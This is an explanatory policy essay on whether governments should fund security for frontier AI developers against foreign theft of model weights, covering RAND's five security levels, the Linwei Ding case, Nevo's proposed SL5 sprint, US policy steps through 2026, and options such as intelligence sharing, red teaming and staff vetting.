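# Should governments pay to secure frontier AI labs?

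## What is being protected, from whom, and who pays today

Frontier AI developers are companies whose AI models are the most capable available or close to it. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model is a very large file of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. Foreign intelligence services therefore have reason to want the file, and people who work on AI policy disagree about who should pay to stop them.

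Suppose one such service tries to steal the weights of a developer's newest model. Its officers can look for an unknown flaw in the company's software, bribe or blackmail an engineer, or tamper with a server before it reaches the data center. The developer can defend against all of this to some extent with guards, isolated networks, staff vetting and a large security team. All of these cost money, and most of them slow the researchers down. If the defense fails, the developer loses the exclusive use of an expensive product. The public may lose more, such as a lead over a rival state or any control over who uses a dangerous tool. The developer has no obvious reason to pay to prevent the public's share of that loss, and the question is whether taxpayers should.

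### What a stolen copy is worth

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, as a computer repeatedly adjusts them using huge amounts of text and other data. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, focused on protecting weights because they combine everything that went into the training: the data, the algorithms and the computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These prices are old and the models have long been surpassed, but what matters to a thief is how small the running cost is relative to the training cost, because a thief pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND considers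 the architecture harder to protect than the weights, since an engineer can memorize it and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

Money may be the smaller part of the loss when a model is stolen. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training a developer adds before release. The developer also loses control over who uses the model and for what.

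Someone who steals a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. Modest hardware is enough for a small team of hackers, but serving millions of customers takes data centers full of specialized chips, and China, the country that American officials worry about most, is short of them. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith said the best American AI chips were roughly five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones. He also cited an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei would produce only one or two percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. This shortage probably hinders a commercial rival more than an intelligence service, which may need only one working copy and a few users.

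A thief who stole only a model's weights would have a good model but no way to make the next one, because they would lack the lab's staff and what those people know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats this know-how as a separate target and lists 44 ways to steal it. Know-how is harder to contain than weights because it sits in source code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and some of it can leak in a short conversation.

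A stolen model loses value as newer ones are released. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have lagged American ones by seven months on average. Very roughly, then, a copy of the newest American model would save a Chinese developer seven months, after which it would have to steal again or catch up unaided. The theft could become much more valuable if, as Thiergart expects, models take over much of the work of AI research and progress speeds up sharply. A stolen model would then do some of the research that the thief lacks the staff for, and seven months would bring much more progress than it does now.

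### Five levels of protection

Nevo and colleagues interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government to work out what it would take to keep weights safe. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from password guessing to armed break-in, and used the experts' help to estimate which kinds of attackers could carry out each one. From this they built a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

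| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Tight limits on staff access to weights, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
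| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, of the kind they can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

The limit on how fast data can leave shows how the upper levels differ from ordinary corporate security. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, an intruder who has beaten every other defense needs more than three weeks to extract two terabytes, which gives the security team that long to notice. But the limit also slows legitimate traffic. Some of RAND's experts thought it was extremely useful, with little disruption to ordinary work, while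 others thought it was both ineffective and harmful.

They disagreed about much else at the top of the scale, though nearly all accepted the measures for SL1 and SL2. At one extreme, some thought SL3 measures would already stop any attacker; at the other, some thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The public has little left to pay for beyond good commercial practice if the first group is right, and would be paying for protection that does not work if the second is. RAND's position lies between the two. It judged SL5 impossible to reach in 2024 because it required equipment that had not yet been developed, and thought developers would likely need help from the national security community to get there.

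A state that has already collected secret software flaws can use one against an AI company at little extra expense. The company has to pay to defend every route at once, because a better firewall won't stop a bribed employee. RAND gives two figures that suggest the scale of state resources: a former FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and the US Defense Department alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

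### Where developers stand

Developers do not publish their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. Thiergart co-leads a cross-industry group of about 40 people working to make SL5 possible for American developers. Thiergart's personal estimate in May 2025 was that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, a few of the most advanced had perhaps started on parts of SL4, and some were well below the rest. Some researchers still had weights on their laptops. The estimate is based on informal contact with the companies and is now a year and a half old. Security teams have presumably made progress since, but it is hard to tell from outside how much.

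The developers' plans from the same period stopped short of SL5. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended security at about SL4 for its most worrying category of model. Anthropic said it had put in place a standard meant to stop most attackers, but not state programs that specifically target the company. It planned a stricter standard against states for later models but had not yet specified it.

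Evidence from 2026 suggests that a gap remains at the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of detailed requirements for that level, and any company is unlikely to have fully met a standard that was still being drafted. Feith told Congress the same year that American labs, though capable, face states whose capabilities and intelligence no private company can match. This is the judgment of a witness who wants the government to do more, but it fits what RAND heard from its experts two years earlier.

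### The evidence of espionage

Four former officials discussed the threat at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, 2026, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would today be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because the fight against terrorism after 2001 drew resources away from it. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the targets now include many private companies.

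A House committee on China had heard similar warnings in June, although other witnesses cautioned against broad measures aimed at China (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). All these warnings are expert opinion about what a rival would want to do, and Defense One's account of the July hearing includes no case of stolen weights.

The best-documented case of theft from a frontier developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said Ding began taking confidential files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, and he also founded his own AI company in China. The files ran to thousands of pages. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, the government identified 105 documents as trade secrets, which describe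 how Google designs its AI chips and combines them into supercomputers for training large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

In August, the trial judge threw out Ding's convictions on all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that he intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stand, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing the conviction (MLex, *Former Google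 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Feith presents the Ding case as a warning to the labs, and that seems right about insiders. One employee took valuable secrets from a company that Thiergart says most people regard as a leader in security. But the secrets were designs, not model weights, and the court found too little evidence of a link to the Chinese state. A dishonest employee is an SL3 problem on RAND's scale, so the case is a good argument for finishing SL3 but is little help in deciding whether anyone should pay for SL5.

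RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Those were leaks to the public, not thefts by a foreign intelligence service.

The lack of a well-documented state theft of weights is probably only weak evidence that none has happened. Top-level state intruders often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a documented case is not evidence that a theft has happened, either, and a government that pays to secure labs will be acting mostly on what it knows about the motives and abilities of foreign intelligence services.

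### Who pays now

Frontier AI developers pay for most of their own security today. RAND wrote its security benchmarks for the companies to implement themselves and left government action outside its scope. Security teams, hardened data centers and staff monitoring are ordinary business expenses, which each company weighs against other things it could buy.

Governments give labs some free advice. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes a warning that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber defense agency CISA published in September 2026 about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs and so involves no theft of weights. The White House has also told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI, but, according to Defense One, it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence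 framework for AI like the one it ordered for quantum technology. In 2026 Feith was still asking for durable channels through which agencies could share classified threat information with the labs and help them vet staff, which suggests that any existing arrangements are patchy.

Taxpayers also pay after a theft. The Ding case took a federal investigation, an 11-day trial and a round of sanctions, none of which undid the theft. Paying for some prevention might save a government money, but only if it buys protection that the developer would not have bought anyway.

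Some public help would need no payment. Thiergart suggested offering access to cheaper power, or exemptions from building rules, to developers that reach a certain security level. Most proposals, though, involve either cost-sharing, where public money covers part of a private firm's security spending, or services that a government provides itself.

| Form of support | What it means |
|---|---|
| Grant or tax credit | Public money, or a lower tax bill, for security work that the developer carries out |
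| Matching grant | A subsidy that pays a fixed share of each dollar the developer spends on security |
| In-kind support | Services instead of money, such as threat intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting |
| Co-built facility | A secure data center that government and industry plan and pay for jointly, whoever owns it |
| Government contract | A purchase of AI services at a price that covers the security the government requires |
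| Insurance backstop | A public promise to cover a developer's losses from an attack above a set amount |

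## The view that the state should build and pay for the highest level of protection

Some people who work on AI security think the United States government should build highly secure data centers for frontier AI and pay for a large part of them. They see SL5 as the state's job because only other states can mount the attacks it has to stop. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that securing frontier labs is a national security responsibility, and that the government should stop leaving it to companies as a business decision.

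The most detailed plan is Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Nevo was the lead author of RAND's study of model weight security, and the essay covers government action, which that study left aside.

Nevo doubts that companies will reach SL5 unaided, because much of the harm from a compromised model would fall on other people and a company that spent heavily alone would lose ground to its rivals. Nevo proposes that the government run a "sprint" over two or three years, in which the National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the agencies. The sprint should prevent sabotage and secret changes to models as well as theft, Nevo argues, since the armed forces and much of the economy increasingly depend on AI.

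### The five parts of the sprint

The agencies in the plan include DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for AI testing and standards.

| Area | Who would act | What they would do or pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Software | NSA, CISA, DARPA | Tools that audit AI companies' code, rewrite unsafe programs and prove that programs behave as intended |
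| Hardware | DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department, CISA or CAISI | Research on equipment that resists physical attack, transfer of government technology to industry, test laboratories, a map of the supply chain |
| People | CISA, with CAISI and the Pentagon's counterintelligence and vetting agency | Screening of staff with sensitive access, technical help with access controls |
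| Facilities | The Defense or Energy Department, with CAISI, Commerce and Homeland Security | A feasibility study, pilot sites, full-scale secure data centers |
| Shared operations | NSA, Cyber Command, the CIA and other intelligence agencies | Quarterly test attacks, threat reports, faster security clearances |

The software work is mostly research. A leading AI company can have up to billions of lines of code, too many for people to check by hand. The NSA would develop ways to search this code for flaws, including flaws in outside software that the company's programs rely on, and share these methods with developers and large cloud companies. DARPA already has a program that translates old software into a safer programming language, and Nevo would extend this kind of work to AI systems. DARPA would also pay to improve formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program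 does what its specification requires. Few engineers know how to do this, so Nevo wants tools that a company without specialists could use.

Hardware is harder, partly because the government would have to share secrets. It has technology that resists tampering and blocks the signals electronic equipment gives off, but it has kept some of the anti-tampering technology from industry. Leaking signals can reveal details of a model. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites a report by the firm Gladstone AI on an attack that reconstructs a small model's architecture from its hardware's power use alone. Nevo would have agencies license or release the relevant technology and use federal small-business research grants to help companies build it into ordinary products.

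The Commerce Department would also trace the parts of AI systems from the factory to the data center, including along shipping routes where someone could tamper with them. Nevo suggests that the government might then invest in domestic production of the most critical parts, or keep a reserve of them similar to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The comparison is imperfect because AI chips, unlike oil, become less useful over five years in storage.

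Personnel security would probably cost the least. CISA would design background checks for staff who handle sensitive systems, though Congress might have to change employment law first. Nevo points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. A few employees who could each undermine the security of an important system might eventually need personal protection. For the shared operations, other writers want the government to provide test attacks and threat intelligence without building anything.

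### From a study to a government-owned site

Most of the money would go to the facilities. Nevo argues that no existing site can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, and that nobody is likely to build such a site without government support.

The plan starts with a feasibility study. CAISI and the Defense and Energy Departments would look for government or commercial sites they could refit. They would also write detailed construction requirements and work out what legal authority the project needs and who should operate it.

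The Defense or Energy Department would then build or fund a few small pilot sites. These would run finished models but not do the main stage of training. Engineers would use them to test individual SL5 components, fix design problems and train staff. The pilots would also do sensitive work for government customers, so they would be useful even if the larger project went no further. If a developer discovered after training that a model was too important to leave in an ordinary data center, it could move the weights to a pilot site.

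Full-scale construction would follow only if the pilots succeeded. Either department could lead it, and intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence. AI developers, chip makers, cloud companies and specialized builders would also take part. The government would own the sites and run them in partnership with industry, similar to the Energy Department's national laboratories. At most of those laboratories, the government owns the land and buildings and hires a university or company to manage the work. Only government-vetted people whose work was necessary to operate the site could enter.

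Nevo expects all this to cost tens of billions of dollars. For scale, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill for the 2027 fiscal year, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), includes about $56 billion for the pay and related costs of the Army's active-duty soldiers.

The estimate is hard to interpret because Nevo does not divide it between taxpayers and companies, or between security and computing. A large AI data center is expensive even without special protection, mostly because of its chips. If developers rented space in a government site instead of buying computing power elsewhere, their rent would cover much of the cost, and the subsidy would be only the extra expense of SL5. If developers stayed away, taxpayers would own an expensive building with chips that lost value every year. Government work could fill some of the space, though perhaps not tens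 of billions of dollars' worth.

### Paying now to be able to choose later

Nevo argues for starting work on SL5 before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. The argument is based on option value, which is the value of being able to do something later without committing to it now. Nevo judged in 2025 that if national security suddenly came to depend on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would still be years from being able to do it. A model's abilities can become dangerous faster than a government can design and build a secure site, so a government that waits for proof that it needs one will leave the model exposed during the years of construction.

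Nevo therefore separates developing the means of protection from deciding to use them. The government could later require companies to adopt SL5, reward them for doing so or leave the choice to them. It could also use the tools itself to protect models it received from companies. Nevo accepts that security and speed conflict but points out that tools don't slow anyone down until someone deploys them. The conflict returns, however, when someone has to decide whether to move a model and its researchers into an isolated building.

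Suppose, using invented figures, that $2 billion of studies, research and pilots would let a secure site open two years earlier, and that there is a one in five chance of needing the site. The early work is worth its price if those two years of protection, when needed, are worth more than $10 billion ($2 billion divided by 0.2). That seems plausible for a model that would help a rival state attack power grids or design weapons. If the government instead builds the whole site in advance for $30 billion and has no other use for it, the protection has to be worth more than $150 billion when needed. This could still be a good purchase if a theft would be disastrous enough, but the case for it depends much more on the probability of needing the site and how long it stays useful.

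Option value is therefore a strong argument for the early stages of Nevo's plan and a weaker one for the last stage. This is consistent with Nevo's sequence, in which full-scale construction waits for the results of the pilots. It gives less support to the view that the government should commit now to paying for everything.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the legal research organization LawAI make a more general argument of this type in *Radical Optionality*. They think that if transformative AI may arrive soon, almost anything governments can do to improve the outcome even slightly will be worth its cost. They favor early steps, such as reporting requirements and whistleblower protection, that build government capacity without significantly hindering innovation. Their principle is less helpful for expensive projects. Money and skilled security engineers are limited, and a rule that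 approves nearly everything doesn't help a government decide whether to spend its next billion on a new facility or on better security at the data centers developers already use.

Moving weights to a secure emergency shelter also does nothing about copies thieves have already made. An intruder who has been inside a developer's network for months may well have the model before anyone at the company realizes how dangerous it is. The shelter is most useful if the government and the developer use it early, preferably before training ends, but that is when they will know least about whether the model needs it.

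### Narrower and wider versions

Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, reaches a similar position by comparing AI labs to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories. Arnold thinks a full equivalent of the Manhattan Project may be unnecessary, and proposes rules that depend on a model's risk. Low-risk models would be unregulated. Companies with intermediate-risk models would have to be open about safety testing but keep their weights secret. The riskiest models would require government-audited data centers, federal clearances and continuous security training for staff, and a classification system that would make the models and the methods for building them state secrets.

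Signs that a model belongs in the top group would include the ability to plan strategically and make decisions on its own. Arnold proposes that a task force of lab executives, independent scientists and national security officials set the boundaries between groups.

Auditing a company's data center is much cheaper for taxpayers than owning one. Arnold still wants public money involved, and describes security spending as a "strategic co-investment" that would strengthen the leading labs financially. The article has no budget or formula for sharing costs, but it is clearer about what the labs would give up. A company whose main product becomes a state secret may find it hard to sell that product. A separate objection is based on the fear that this kind of protection would amount to nationalization.

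Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask for much less. They wrote after Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos Preview had hacking abilities the company judged too dangerous for public release. They want the White House to speed up standards for high-security data centers and research on tamper-resistant hardware. They also want a small secure site for running models, to find out whether advanced protection is feasible and what it costs. This is close to Nevo's pilot stage, but with no commitment to anything larger. The only sum they name is at least $84 million a year for all of CAISI's work, and it would not pay for a data center.

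Other proposals would widen the project to include allies. A 2024 paper from the Hoover Institution calls for an agenda of "coalition intelligence and defense" on frontier AI, and warns that other leaders will put their own countries' interests first, just as American leaders do. A secure facility shared by several allies would spread the cost and give countries without a leading developer some access to the best models. But each additional partner would add risk, because more people would have access and more governments would be vetting them, and bribery and planted employees are among the main worries at SL5. The partners would also have to agree on whose models to protect and who could use them, which might take longer than building the facility.

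### What Washington has done so far

American officials have adopted several of these ideas in principle. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed building high-security data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies. These would protect the government's own use of AI, but they would protect a developer's newest model only if the developer moved the model's weights there and kept no copies elsewhere.

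In the plan, the administration also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), in July 2026. The draft covers threats, gaps in current security and basic recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). For a workshop the same month, NIST scheduled talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and on the SL5 requirements that Thiergart's group is writing. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found the plan's 103 recommendations in varying states of progress in late August.

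The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, is the closest the president has come to Nevo's plan. It gave officials 90 days to write a roadmap for national security agencies' access to computing power, including new AI facilities with high security requirements. It also gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint test attacks, help with vetting staff, better security for data centers, and research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone." These measures cover a good part of Nevo's list. However, the memorandum came with no money, and agencies can carry it out only as far as Congress funds them.

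Congress sets defense policy and permits programs in an authorization act, then provides the money in a separate appropriations act. The authorization act for 2026 became law in December 2025 (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, including one that creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on future AI. Another provision requires the Pentagon to consider the energy and usage requirements of data centers at military bases (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*), which is much less than paying for SL5.

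The 2027 defense authorization bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October 2026 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). One amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have officials assess the value of a centralized, highly secure facility and define which AI systems would gravely threaten national security if an adversary stole them, possibly borrowing from the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets. If Congress adopts this amendment, it will have ordered only roughly the first stage of Nevo's plan.

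Funding is further behind. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that in June the House added language to its defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centers proposed for military bases. The Senate's version was still a committee draft in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was supposed to fund. A January 2025 executive order also made federal sites available for AI data centers, according to the think tank CNAS (2025), and the Energy Department is one of the agencies with suitable land. A site on federal land may be easier to guard, but the company that builds there still has to pay for SL5.

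As of early December 2026, no law appears to fund an SL5 data center for developers' weights. Feldman and colleagues address their eight measures to the president, who can order agencies to help but cannot spend tens of billions of dollars without Congress's approval.

### Whether the building will suit the hardware

The case for full-scale sites is weakest in assuming that a design chosen now will still work for the hardware available when the site opens. RAND found in 2024 that SL5 needed equipment that did not yet exist. Nevo's program would pay to develop that equipment, with a minimum goal of level 5 on the government's nine-level scale of technology readiness. Components at that level work in realistic tests but still need a good deal of engineering before anyone can install thousands of them, so a site could be built before its equipment is ready.

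The networks inside AI data centers add to the difficulty. Traditional security focuses on traffic entering and leaving a building. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, points out that a cluster of chips training a model sends extremely high volumes of data between its own machines. Defenses at the outer edge of the network miss this traffic, so some of the protection has to sit inside the cluster, where it depends on how the chips and cables are arranged. When chip makers change that arrangement, security engineers may have to redo their work.

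Nevo's pilots would test sites that only run models, which are easier to secure than sites that train them. A site that only runs models can keep its outgoing traffic small, because answers take up far less space than the weights do. Researchers who train models need to run experiments all day, move large files and change their software often. A successful pilot would therefore be weak evidence that a training site could reach SL5 without becoming too slow for anyone to want to use.

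Models change quickly too. Rosen and Covino cite an estimate that model performance doubles every four months. At that pace, it would double six to nine times during the two or three years of Nevo's sprint. A more capable model does not necessarily need a bigger building, but planners would still be guessing at the needs of systems very different from any they had seen.

Some of the investment would last, however. Fences, guards, vetted staff, secure power supplies and rooms that block stray signals should remain useful through several generations of chips if builders leave room for changes in power and cooling. Standards can also be flexible. FAI suggests adding AI-specific requirements to the security controls that NIST already publishes, and Thiergart's group has taken a similar approach to SL5. Such requirements can apply to buildings with different designs, and the government can revise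 them without tearing down existing buildings.

A secure site also protects only the copies of a model inside it, which may limit its usefulness more than the hardware does. A company that sells a model to millions of people keeps working copies of the weights in many commercial data centers, and a thief needs to steal only one of them. Government-owned sites would make most sense for models that developers have finished but not released, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Rosen and Covino note that companies typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all, so there may usually be a few such models worth protecting. A site for these models could be much smaller than one for the whole industry, but it would be much less useful for protecting each model once the developer started selling it.

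## The view that the state should give expertise and intelligence instead of money

Most working copies of a commercial model will stay in ordinary data centers whatever the state builds, and leading developers can raise large sums to protect them. Some people who work on AI policy conclude that the government should supply only what developers cannot buy, such as secret intelligence about foreign hackers.

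### A bargain with the developers

Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins (2025) propose an exchange between the AI industry and the state in *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. Both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. Buchanan, who testified at the July 2026 House hearing, also advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, which would benefit from the help they propose.

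Supporters of this view point out that private investors now fund AI on a scale that once required government money. But they think developers alone can't secure enough electricity, a steady supply of foreign talent or a good defense against foreign spies. The government would help with all three. In return, developers would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI, and work with officials on its risks.

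Buchanan and Collins cite Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. They want companies to pay for the new supply and the government to speed up permits and grid connections. They divide responsibility for security similarly. "AI companies bear the primary responsibility for defending their networks and organizations," they write, but they want the government to provide intelligence about hacking attempts, guidance on security procedures and help vetting international talent.

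Vetting is an important part of this bargain. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study that found that 70 percent of top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and want the country to admit more. A foreign intelligence service can threaten an employee's relatives who live in its country, so admitting more foreign researchers also gives some of these services more people to pressure.

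### What RAND's interviews led to

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) worked out the security help in much more detail in a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. Buchanan was one of the study's two peer reviewers, so the two proposals are not entirely independent. Between January and March 2025, the team asked 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity which protections developers found hardest to put in place and what the government could offer that others couldn't.

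Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to improve security at AI labs. Three would hold developers to common standards. Under the fourth, developers regulate themselves and the government helps those that want help. Mitch and colleagues rate this voluntary model lowest for security, because it improves only some areas and only at companies that take part. They present it as an option for policymakers who think the costs of enforced standards are too high.

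Part of the help would be technical standards. The RAND team compared 126 security measures for levels SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and found several measures that none of the five covered in detail. One was software that tests defenses by trying to smuggle the weights out, so security engineers have no agreed specification for building or buying it. Mitch and colleagues want NIST to write the missing standards with the industry, but they warn that its usual process may be too slow for AI and that a rushed standard could lock in a poor method.

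Some standards need research first. Confidential computing, for example, isolates sensitive data such as model weights while a chip processes them. Chip makers already sell it, but as of 2025 nobody had used it at the scale of a frontier training run. The RAND team suggests that public money could pay for large-scale tests, so even this version of the position involves some spending on research.

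### Sharing intelligence

Mitch and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threat information by who can use it. Strategic intelligence covers which states are targeting frontier models and how hard they are trying, and it helps executives decide how much to spend on security. Operational intelligence describes the methods of a particular hacking campaign. Tactical information consists of technical clues, such as the internet addresses an intruder uses, that a security team can search for the same day.

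One interviewee from industry complained that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too little that would help executives make decisions. Interviewees also said that companies don't know whom to call because so many agencies offer information. The RAND team therefore wants a single agency to deal with the labs.

Suppose an intelligence agency discovers that foreign hackers are sending AI researchers links to fake login pages. It writes a "tearline," a summary that leaves out secret sources and methods, and the lead agency passes this to the labs. Each lab searches its network and reports the result, even if it finds nothing. The lead agency removes the labs' names, sends the combined results back to the intelligence agencies, and gives more detail to any lab that found signs of the attack. Both sides learn from the exchange because the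 labs can see their own networks and the agencies can see more of what the attackers are doing elsewhere.

A tearline, the part of an intelligence report cleared for wider release, can go to a whole security team but may leave out the most useful details. An employee with a security clearance can see more, but only in a secured room, and can't share it with most colleagues. Google already handles classified information, while newer labs may have no such rooms.

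Past experience with government sharing of threat information is discouraging. RAND cites a 2019 survey in which fewer than one in five IT practitioners named a government program as their main source of threat information, and notes that companies made little use of several earlier federal platforms. Frontier developers might benefit more than the average company, because the most capable state hackers have more reason to attack them and commercial threat reports are probably weakest on those hackers.

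### Test attacks

A red team is a group of specialists who attack an organization with its permission to find its weaknesses. Many AI labs already have their own or hire one. Some government teams can also use classified intelligence to imitate a particular state's methods, and they can run longer tests. Commercial tests typically last two or three months, according to RAND's review of providers' websites, but CISA's red team once spent eight months testing a federal civilian agency. It broke in, took control of parts of the network and looked for routes into other systems.

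Longer red-team tests are valuable because a short test may end before the attackers reach anything important. CISA already offers red-team tests free to public and private organizations, and the NSA offers free security services to defense contractors. Mitch and colleagues would extend free red teaming to American frontier labs.

They also name several obstacles. Government red teams have trouble hiring and keeping staff, and the Pentagon already wants more tests than these teams can easily provide. CISA lost red-team staff in the government's efficiency reviews of early 2025. Developers may not want federal hackers near their trade secrets and customers' data, and may fear that any weakness the hackers find will bring closer government scrutiny.

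The RAND team suggests building trust by starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the government's attackers and the lab's defenders work together openly. The defenders can watch each technique and adjust their alarms. But these exercises can't show whether the defenders would notice an attack they weren't expecting, which is what a lab facing a foreign intelligence service most needs to know.

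Free security testing can reveal a weakness, but the developer still has to pay to fix it. If a red team discovers that intruders could copy the weights because outgoing traffic is too fast, the developer has to decide whether to limit that traffic and slow down its own researchers. Free testing should help a good deal where developers don't know about a weakness, but it will help much less where they know about it and have decided that fixing it isn't worth the expense or disruption.

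### Checking staff

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help labs vet employees.

| Option | What the government does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Investigates the person's background, then keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism records | Only US citizens qualify |
| Partial investigation | Runs selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, and gives the lab its assessment | Agencies would need new legal authority |
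| Name check | Searches security databases and tells the lab whether the person passed | It finds only people already in the databases |

Security clearances suit the AI industry poorly because so many of its researchers are foreign nationals. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which grants them, also has a large backlog. A partial investigation is the most promising of the three options for this industry because it could include foreign nationals and would leave the hiring decision to the lab.

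Name checks are the simplest help for the state to give, and chemical plants offer a precedent. They once had to check staff and visitors against a federal terrorism watchlist, and the checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who sought access. But a competent intelligence service will probably choose someone who isn't on any list.

An adversary may also recruit someone who already works at the lab. Linwei Ding had been at Google for about three years before the thefts began, so a check at the time of hiring would probably have missed him. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers concluded from an alleged recording attempt that AI companies need tighter controls on which employees can reach sensitive information. Developers can set up those controls without government help.

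### What a free service is worth

A free service is still a subsidy, because taxpayers pay the people who provide it. The RAND study puts no dollar value on free red teaming, but by its figures, CISA's eight-month test lasted about as long as three or four ordinary commercial tests.

As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose that ten specialists work on such a test for eight months and that each costs the government $300,000 a year. One test would cost $2 million, and testing five developers a year would cost $10 million, far less than the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo expects the SL5 sprint to cost. This estimate leaves out the value of the classified intelligence, which has no market price.

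CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, presents intelligence sharing and security advice as low-cost measures with little downside. They do seem inexpensive, but the bigger problem may be a shortage of specialists. A red team that spends eight months at a rich AI company can't spend those months at a water utility with no security staff of its own. Charging developers for the service would recover the salaries but would not quickly produce more specialists.

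### Which agency should be responsible

Several writers want the government to organize its help better. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a Cipher Brief opinion article from before the July 2025 AI Action Plan, asks the president to make AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector. The United States gives this status to parts of the economy whose failure would do widespread harm, such as energy, and each sector has a lead agency that coordinates federal help.

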